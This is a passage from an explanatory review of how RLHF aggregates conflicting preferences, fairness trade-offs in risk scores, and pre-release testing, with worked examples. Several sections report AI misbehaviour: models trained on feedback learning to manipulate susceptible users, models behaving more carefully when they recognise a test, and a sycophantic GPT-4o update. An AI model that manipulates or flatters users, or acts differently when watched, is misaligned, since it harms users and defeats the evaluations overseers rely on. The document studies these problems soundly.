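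Near-copies matter for language models because the models generate the answers that raters compare, and they often word the same answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, proved that standard reward learning is vulnerable to near-copies. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, which requires somebody to define how similar two answers are.

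A real reward model has another weakness. It uses the same parameters to score every answer, so it can't adjust each score freely. Ge and colleagues proved that such a model can score answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A. This can happen because fitting the many other comparisons well can outweigh fitting the unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues point out that every standard voting rule would avoid this error.

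### Who loses from the vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an invented assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Training on users' choices therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students could lose their chance of affording college.

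They prove that any method that learns only from such pooled comparisons will get the order of average values wrong for some population, so better analysis of the same data cannot reliably prevent this error. They also warn against giving intense preferences more weight, since a system that serves whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

Conflict can also come from the instructions raters receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases. One trained only on the harmlessness choices did so in 4%, but it identified helpful answers no better than chance. A model trained on both scored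 the harmful answer higher in 25%.

They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13%, but made the model two percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful answers. The reward models are now old, but the method is still useful because it can detect a disagreement even if nobody recorded which instructions each rater had.

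*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, is right that averaging hides conflict, but it goes too far when it claims that a pooled reward model can't tell full agreement from an even split. An answer wins 100% of comparisons in the first case and 50% in the second. Pooled choices can't distinguish an even split between people who care deeply from a population that doesn't care at all.

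### How much value the vote can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a ratio they call distortion, which is the highest average value any assistant could achieve divided by the average value the trained assistant achieves. Values run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At $\beta = 5$, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

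If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for some population. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the achievable average value. At $\beta = 10$ it can guarantee only 20%. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse for the same reason as in the 60/40 example, where doubling the values put A back in front.

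For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. When developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no limit if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use scores, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of the comparisons. If preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each answer some of the time. But it can still do badly in particular cases, such as the 60/40 example, where it would always give A.

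The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole, not subgroups, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out. The paper looks for methods that protect several overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of groups soon becomes impractical because ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, each with little data.

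These results describe worst-case populations constructed by mathematicians. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the preferences of 2,387 real people from their choices between language-model answers, then calculates how each person would fare under different ways of combining those preferences. Some people fared worse under RLHF than if the assistant had picked between the two answers at random. Maximising the average value directly also left some people worse off than random choice, so better aggregation doesn't eliminate the problem.

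They also proved that, under their assumptions, RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. In the 60/40 example, this method chooses A 60% of the time, for an average value of 1.16. A coin flip would give 1.3, and always choosing B would give 2.0. The proof assumes that questions in use have the same mix as those in training, which the earlier sections give reasons to doubt.

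A developer could require that nobody does worse than under a random choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the best assistant that meets this requirement. On the real data, that assistant protected everyone but somewhat reduced average value, and a small number of people accounted for most of the reduction. With only A and B to choose from, the only assistant that meets the requirement is the coin flip, which falls 0.7 short of the achievable 2.0. An assistant that answers many questions has more ways to meet it, because it can make up a person's loss on one question with a gain on another.

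The preference estimates behind these results are rough. Each person's preferences were estimated from about 57 comparisons on average, and a model of this kind correctly predicted about 75% of the choices held back from fitting. Some people who appear to lose may have had their preferences estimated wrongly.

### Equal error rates can be impossible

Models that classify people raise a similar conflict, and better data on preferences would not help. Suppose a model flags people as high-risk in two groups of 2,000 people each. In the first group, 1,000 people have the outcome (a base rate of 50%), and in the second, 400 do (20%). In both groups, the model misses 30% of the people who have the outcome, and 80% of the people it flags have it (its precision).

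In the first group, the model correctly flags 700 people. For these to make up 80% of all flags, there must be 875 flags, of which 175 are wrong. That is 17.5% of the 1,000 people without the outcome. In the second group it correctly flags 280 people out of 350, and the 70 wrong flags are 4.4% of the 1,600 people without the outcome. An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to get a flag, and arithmetic alone forces this result. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gives the general formula,

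$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}),$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, $p$ the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 4.4% with the same precision, the model would have to miss 82.5% of the people in that group who have the outcome.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can't meet three conditions at once unless prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate. The conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that people with the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people without the outcome do too.

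Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. A judge who relies on the score has reason to care most about precision, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about false positives.

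### When the target stands in for what people want

A conflict can be harder to see when the model predicts something that only resembles what people want. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

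Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the share of Black patients at that level from 18% to 47%.

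The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a held-out test of its stated objective would not have revealed a problem. Retraining on newer cost data wouldn't have helped. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. This is the strongest case in this area because the researchers had scores, costs and health records for the same patients. But the case also depends on someone deciding that the programme should serve the sickest patients, and an insurer that wanted to reduce spending could defend the original target.

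Social media feeds have a similar problem, because platforms often rank posts by the chance that a user will click, reply or share. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with chronological order in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but did not say they preferred its political tweets.

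Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content, but it also risked showing people more posts from their own political side. The conflict is partly between users and the platform, partly within each user, and partly with people outside the feed who are affected by the resulting politics. Asking users what they want addresses only the first two conflicts.

Choices between chatbot answers can mislead in the same way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that users requested truthfulness more than any other value, yet sometimes picked the answer with more errors. They may not have noticed the errors, which would make their choices poor evidence of what they want. The study also found wishes that a choice between two answers can't express, such as wanting a behaviour on request but never by default.

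### Assistants that serve several parties

An assistant often has to serve people who want different things in the same conversation. Suppose a travel company builds an assistant on another company's language model and tells it to recommend the travel company's tours. A traveller asks for the cheapest way to see a glacier, and villagers living below the glacier want fewer visitors. The travel company is the operator, the traveller is the user, and the villagers are outsiders.

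The companies that develop these models mostly handle such conflicts by ranking the parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts the company's own rules above the operator's instructions and the operator's above the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has Claude trust operators roughly as an employee trusts an employer, with some protections for users that operators can't remove. For example, the travel company may limit the assistant to the company's own tours, but the assistant should still tell the traveller what it can't help with and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests.

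Ranking the parties avoids having to measure how much each one cares, which pooled choices fail to measure. It works less well for the villagers, who have no rank because they give no instructions. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to consider the interests of people outside the conversation, but leaves Claude to judge how much weight to give them.

Written rules also leave many conflicts unresolved. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve leading models. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Where they disagreed most, OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's own rules much more often, and in some cases the rules contradicted each other or were too vague to settle the choice. Newer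 models have since replaced the ones tested, but even if they follow their rules better, the gaps in the rules still matter, because a model that follows its rules perfectly still has to act when they conflict.

### Time changes whose preferences count

The people whose preferences trained a model are often not the people who use it later. Suppose 60% of the original raters preferred A to B, but only 40% of current users do. The old reward model still scores A higher by 0.41. Retraining on new choices would correct this, provided the new raters resemble the current users.

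The model can also drive away users who want something other than what it gives them. Suppose the assistant always gives A and half of the people who wanted B stop using it. Of every 100 original users, 60 who prefer A and 20 who prefer B remain, so A now wins 75% of comparisons and its lead in score grows from 0.41 to 1.10. The developer also sees average satisfaction rise, although the assistant has become no better for anyone.

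The conflict over error rates can return when base rates change. Suppose the hospital alert model at first performs equally well for two groups on every measure, and deterioration later becomes rarer in one of them. A smaller share of that group's alerts will then be correct, as in the earlier prevalence example, even though the model is the same.

The problem is harder when the system changes what people want. Suppose a user values a month of news at 6 and a month of outrage at 4. After one month of outrage, she values news at 2 and outrage at 9. Which feed is better for her over a year depends on whether one judges by her original tastes or her new ones.

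| Tastes used to judge the year | Twelve months of news | Twelve months of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Her original tastes | 72 | 48 |
| Her tastes at each moment | 72 | 103 |
| The tastes the outrage feed creates | 24 | 108 |

A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment would learn to change a user's tastes. Judging everything by her original tastes prevents this, but it would also penalise a music service that taught her to love jazz, even though the satisfaction scores could be identical in the two cases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences can change. Each either rewards the system for influence that people might not want or makes it too cautious to be useful. The paper concludes that no simple formula seems to avoid the problem, though it examines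 only eight and doesn't prove that every possible one fails.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. This behaviour would hardly show up in an average over all users.

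### Better ways to combine preferences

Some replies keep a single model and improve how it combines preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons per person instead of one is enough to work out what mix of preferences a population holds. Developers could then choose an objective deliberately, such as the average value or the value for the worst-off group. Voting rules also differ in how easily raters can gain by exaggerating, the same kind of gaming that admission cutoffs produce.

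Another approach is to let the public write the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that had broad support. This model showed less bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well on language and mathematics. However, the organisers decided whom to invite and how to turn votes into rules. As Halpern and colleagues note, written principles are themselves the result of combining preferences, and somebody still has to interpret them when they conflict.

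Instead of choosing one answer for everyone, developers can offer several models, show several answers side by side, or adapt one model to each user. In the 60/40 example, giving each group its preferred answer yields an average value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, more than any single answer could. But personalisation can narrow what people see, and it works only when each person's choice affects nobody else. A hospital can't give one kidney to two patients, and personalising the travel assistant wouldn't help the village.

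When people have to share a decision, it often helps to postpone it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that training one weighting of goals into a model gives up performance under every other weighting. For the hospital alert, this favours training the model to predict risk accurately and letting the ward set the threshold. The manager who wants a page at 4.8% and the patient who wants one at 0.5% can then argue about the threshold without anyone retraining the model. They can also change it when staffing or the mix of patients changes.

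### The case for politics

Most of these replies rely on learning preferences, which assumes that a correct objective exists and that more information will reveal it. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) object to this assumption in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*. They argue that some options differ in kind, so none is better than the others and no common scale exists until the people involved create one. They consider creating that scale a political act, and they want developers to give stakeholders ways to dissent from the system's design as well as rate its outputs.

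Their argument is strongest for the choices that come before any vote. One dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues used asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by five features, including obesity and weekly working hours. A rater who thinks working hours should never matter can ignore them, but the combined result may still give them weight, and the rater cannot object to the question itself. In the care-management case, too, the damaging choice was to predict cost, and even a perfect method for combining patients' views on the resulting scores would have come too late to change it.

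Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives power to whoever sets the weights and the harm floors. They add that ordinary RLHF already sets the weights through the choice of raters, only less visibly.

The political approach has its own weaknesses. Dobbe and colleagues don't test their framework on a deployed system, and they give little evidence that deliberation would produce outcomes that more people accept. People with time and confidence tend to dominate meetings, so deliberation can overlook the same people as a pool of raters does. Deliberation also has to end, because nurses need a threshold now, and a ward that debates for a year is in effect choosing to keep its current threshold for that year.

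Voting and deliberation suit different decisions. When people accept the question, the options and who gets a say, a good voting rule is faster than a debate and easier to check. This probably applies to choosing the tone of a chatbot's answers. But when people dispute whether the system should use working hours at all, or whether cost is an acceptable stand-in for illness, a vote on the outputs settles the dispute in favour of whoever designed the question. Dobbe and colleagues argue that if such a dispute persists, not building the system should remain an option. Keeping that option open is much easier before a hospital has reorganised its night shifts around the model.

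## Testing before release for changing conditions and many users

A hospital can change or drop an alert model most easily before anyone relies on it. A held-out test measures performance only on cases like those in the test set. Developers can't test on future data, but they can test on data from other hospitals and from years after the training period, watch real people use the system, and introduce it gradually. These steps can reveal problems that a held-out test misses, though each has its own limits.

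### Declaring the operating conditions

Safety engineers begin by writing down the conditions in which a system should work, known as its operational design domain. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, gives the example of driver assistance that should operate only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. For the hospital alert model, the conditions might be adult patients on general wards, laboratory results that arrive within an hour, and at least one nurse for every eight patients. Staffing matters even though it is unrelated to the model's inputs, because an alert is useless if nobody is free to answer it.

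*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the domain for aircraft by the properties of the data, whereas definitions for cars usually use scenarios. Using data properties seems to suit the alert model too, since all its information about the ward comes from the records.

Where scenarios work, the National Academies suggest dividing the domain into a complete set of them, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. Engineers then set a separate accuracy target and data requirement for each scenario, with stricter targets where mistakes do more harm. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The National Academies also want a separate team to do the testing and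 collect its own data. If several teams independently write similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are right.

Testing alone can't make a component safe enough for many of these systems. The National Academies compare the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common safety target of one error in a billion. Even if a component made no errors, engineers would need to test it on about three billion independent cases to be 95% confident that it met this target. They therefore design the whole system to tolerate errors, for example by adding radar to a car or slowing it when its camera can't identify an object ahead.

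Someone or something also has to notice when the system leaves its domain. A car might use computer vision to check for fog, but computer vision makes mistakes too. New things can also appear inside the domain, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle on a sunny freeway. Developers can test a novelty detector on examples they kept out of training, but the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check before release whether those examples resemble the novelties the system will encounter. Developers can hardly declare a domain for a general-purpose chatbot, because users can ask it about anything.

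### Splitting the data by time and site

A standard held-out test uses randomly chosen cases, so they come from the same hospitals and months as the training data. A time split trains the model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones, and a site split keeps whole hospitals out of training. Both expose the model to some real distribution shift. In the WILDS benchmark, for example, testing on random cases from the training hospitals would have missed most of the drop in accuracy at the new hospital.

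Testing at new sites can also expose shortcuts a model has learned. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If nearly all the bears in the data stand in snow, a model can use this shortcut and still score well on a random test split. Photographs from a region without snow would reveal the problem.

A time split is most informative when its timing matches the planned use. If a hospital will install the alert model nine months after the training data end and keep it for a year, the test cases should come from months 10 to 21 after the training data end. Developers may retrain on all their data before release so that the model learns from the newest cases. This usually helps, but the retrained model has not itself been tested.

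The number of sites limits what a site split can show, however many patients each site has. Suppose the alert model's error rates at five held-out hospitals are 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 14%, each measured on enough patients to make sampling error negligible. The average is 8%, but if a sixth hospital is a random draw from the same roughly bell-shaped distribution, a 95% prediction interval for its error rate runs from 0% to about 20%. Adding more patients from the same five hospitals would not narrow this interval.

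Old records also can't show how people will respond to the model, because they predate its use. A time split may capture the effects of an ageing population or a new scanner, but it will miss nurses learning to ignore the model's pager alerts.

### What it costs to look at small groups

An average can hide a group for which the model works badly, so testers need disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group, site or period. Suppose a group makes up 2% of 10,000 test cases. It then has 200 cases, and the formula for the held-out margin gives

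$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 200}} \approx 0.096,$$

or 9.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the whole test set. If the model errs on 30 of the 200, the measured error is 15%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5.4% to 24.6%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. A calculation that uses the observed error rate gives a margin of about 5 points, which is enough to establish that the group does worse than a 5% average but leaves the size of the problem uncertain.

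The margin widens if testers examine many groups. For 50 groups of 200 cases each, it is 13.8 points with 95% confidence in all the intervals at once. If testers split one of these groups across four hospitals and four seasons, each cell has about 12 cases and a margin of nearly 40 points.

To measure the group's error as precisely as the overall error, testers need 10,000 cases from that group. A random sample would have to contain 500,000 cases to include that many, so it is much easier to seek out members of the group. Testers still have to choose which groups to examine, and they can't report error rates by a characteristic that nobody recorded.

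Separate results are also useful to a hospital with a different mix of patients. If the model errs on 15% of the small group and 4.8% of everyone else, its average error is 5%. At a hospital where the group makes up 20% of patients, the average would be about 6.8% if each group's error rate stayed the same. The hospital can work this out in advance from the separate figures, but not from the average alone.

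### Four levels of evidence

These tests need only records, but they can't show what people will do with a system. This matters especially for language models, because users decide what to ask and what to believe. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) sort evidence of alignment (whether a system behaves as people want) into four levels.

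- Model level: the properties that training gives the model itself.
- Response level: the quality of its answers to fixed inputs, such as whether they are true.
- Interaction level: its behaviour over a conversation, such as whether it asks about an unclear request or helps the user check an answer.
- Deployment level: the behaviour of the whole system inside an organisation, with its rules and supervision.

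They write deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model, $S$ is everything around it (such as prompts, memory and tools), and $C$ is the setting, including the users and any oversight. Suppose two clinics use the same model. One passes questions straight to it, while the other makes it ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems will respond differently to a question about a drug interaction, and testing $M$ alone cannot show that difference.

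Two outside coders used the papers and documentation of 16 benchmarks to score them on eight properties and find out which levels existing tests cover. They scored each property 0 if the benchmark did not cover it, 1 if it covered it partially and 2 if it explicitly measured it. The coders' agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions or uncertainty. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while following a company's policies, even partly covered the user's control over how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks measured interaction, but they covered different parts of it.

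A benchmark built from real user data can also fail to test interaction. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations, but it scores a single response against a checklist.

The audit is useful evidence of a gap, but it covers only benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues chose, and they derived some of the eight properties from their own earlier work. The finding of zero also depends on one score that the two coders disagreed about. One gave HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, partial credit for helping users check answers, because it includes measures of explanation. The other gave it 0 because those measures serve researchers instead of users. The final score was 0 under a rule that resolved doubtful cases downwards. This rule favours the paper's conclusion, although a single partial score would hardly have changed the overall result.

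### The same instructions, three models

The audit can't show whether the missing measurements would change anyone's view of a system, so Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information a good answer would need, and three were complete. The coders scored the transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. For the incomplete questions, the table shows how well the answers helped users check them, on a scale from 0 to 2.

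| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing information first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user check the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum in all 12 transcripts but made no difference to GPT-4o's. Llama's scores were highest with no special instructions, though the differences could be due to chance. A deployer who tested these instructions on Claude and then switched to GPT-4o would lose the benefit, and testing either model without the instructions would not reveal this problem.

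Each cell of the table rests on only 12 transcripts. After a first round of scoring, the coders discussed borderline cases on a call, tightened the definitions and scored all 180 transcripts again, so their high agreement comes from the second round. There were no human participants, so the scores measure whether an answer contains material for checking, not whether anyone would use it. Claude's perfect score partly reflects instruction-following, because the instructions asked for the same things that the coders were looking for. GPT-4o can evidently state its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify an answer in some circumstances, because it does so in a conversation from outside the experiment that the paper uses to illustrate these instructions.

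The experiment supports the paper's central claim that the system's behavior depends on more than the model. But it contradicts the paper's further claim that evidence from one level sets an upper bound for the levels above. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot, which the paper treats as its response-level baseline, and 2.00 with better instructions. A poor result at a low level can therefore be a reason to improve the system around the model.

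Companies that measure deployed systems through clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks are measuring their own goals, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, who add that a user may return every day without ever being able to check an answer. They propose that developers state which combination of model, surroundings and setting their evidence covers, and write "not measured" where they have none. This takes little effort and would stop some exaggerated claims, but it doesn't supply the missing measurements.

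### People using medical chatbots

In a large randomised study published in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly developing a terrible headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

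The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the best action when alone |
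|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' final answers were much worse. Those with a language model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

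Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of these. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

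Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their success at this was unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. Their success at choosing an action was weakly related.

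The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were reading about an illness instead of suffering from one, because the researchers wanted to limit the risk to them. The gap between models and people also reflects two different tasks, since the models tested alone received a complete description written by doctors, while participants had to decide which details to mention. Patients have to decide that too, so the second task is the relevant one for a public service. The study seems to support the general lesson about testing more strongly than any conclusion about current chatbots.

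### Tests against people and systems that adapt

Participants in a study usually don't try to get around a system, but some people will once it is in use. Testers therefore need opponents who can change their approach after each failure. Suppose that, in a test with a fixed list of old attacks, a chatbot's safety filter stops 99% of attempts to get forbidden advice. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

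The National Academies recommend that the test team design its own attacks and use optimisation methods to search for others. They report that on RobustBench, an established test of image classifiers against deliberate manipulation, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70%. Mathematical proofs can guarantee that some small changes to an image won't alter the answer, but they don't scale to large networks and cover only narrow classes of change.

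People and firms may adapt to a model without meaning to attack it. The ride-hailing platform in the earlier example overestimated its earnings because its test kept the rival's price fixed. A simulation in which the rival also adjusted its price would have avoided this error, but to run it the platform would need to know how the rival sets prices and how passengers choose. Simulated patients matched real patients poorly, which is a reason to distrust such a simulation until it has predicted some real behaviour.

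A successful attack or a harmful response proves that a system has a weakness, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists, particularly if a small team searched for a few weeks and the public will have years. Testers can strengthen that evidence by reporting how many attempts they made, how much they knew about the system and whether they could learn from earlier failed attempts.

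### When a model can recognise a test

Test results predict how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Suppose a language model classifies 90% of test situations and 10% of real situations as tests. It never breaks its rules in situations it classifies as tests, but it breaks them in 5% of those it classifies as real. Testers will measure a violation rate of 0.5%, while the rate in use is 4.5%.

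If training rewards careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, and real work looks different, the careful behaviour may not carry over, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found similar selectivity in models that learned to manipulate only susceptible users.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues found that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), they asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. The models they studied were less likely to act covertly against their instructions when they were more aware of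 being tested. Both studies used models from 2025, so their exact figures are out of date, and neither shows how often current models behave differently in ordinary use than in tests.

Testers can make tests more like real use, for example by replaying real requests with the users' permission. They can also remove obvious signs of a test and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither method establishes that the model can't distinguish tests from real use, so passing an artificial test should count for less if the model is good at detecting such tests.

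### Running silently beside current practice

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this a shadowing study in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* and suggest it as one way to see how a system would fit into a real workflow. For the alert model, the hospital would record every alert without paging a nurse. It could then count how many alerts a night shift would receive and check whether laboratory results arrive in time to be useful.

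The alerts also can't change the outcomes, because no nurse receives them. A silent trial is therefore the best opportunity to measure the model's accuracy on current patients before its alerts begin to affect the recorded outcomes.

Such trials can take long enough for the mix of patients to change. If 20 patients deteriorate each month, the hospital needs about nine months to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of them that the model catches, using the same formula as for the small group.

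Running a trial silently also creates an ethical problem. Researchers can hardly ignore an alert for a patient who seems in danger, but if they pass on warnings, the trial is no longer fully silent. They need to agree beforehand who will review the alerts, how soon, and when to intervene. Because nurses receive no alerts, the trial also can't show whether they would respond in time, neglect other patients or start ignoring the alerts. Jabbour and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the results of a decision process with and without the system, which requires somebody to use it.

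### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the system to a few users or wards first and expands only if the results are good. If the hospital picks the first wards at random, it can compare their patients with those on the remaining wards and estimate whether the alerts help. The hospital also keeps a working alternative in place during the comparison.

Early stages can miss feedback that grows with the number of users. In the bicycle website example from the earlier sections, the influence is 1.2 when every seller sees the website's prediction. If the influence is proportional to the share of sellers who see it, the average price settles at 11.4 with 10% of sellers, close to the 10 it would be without the website. It settles at 25 with half the sellers and at 250 with 80%, and it rises without limit with all of them. A company that measured only the first stage would see almost no problem,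 but it could estimate the influence and stop in time if it measured how far each expansion moved the price.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in several of these ways before releasing it, but withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

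The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the GPT-4o update's results on standard tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked fine. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, and the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it.

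Some expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good measurements. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and that a single default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

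OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates first, and announce even subtle changes. These commitments come from OpenAI's own account, which can't show how well the company has kept them.

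The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over its expert testers. That seems right in hindsight, but it doesn't give a company a rule for the next release. Experts may often feel that something is off about a harmless update, and OpenAI did not report how often this had happened. A more practical response to such a warning would be to delay the release and design a test for whatever is bothering the experts.

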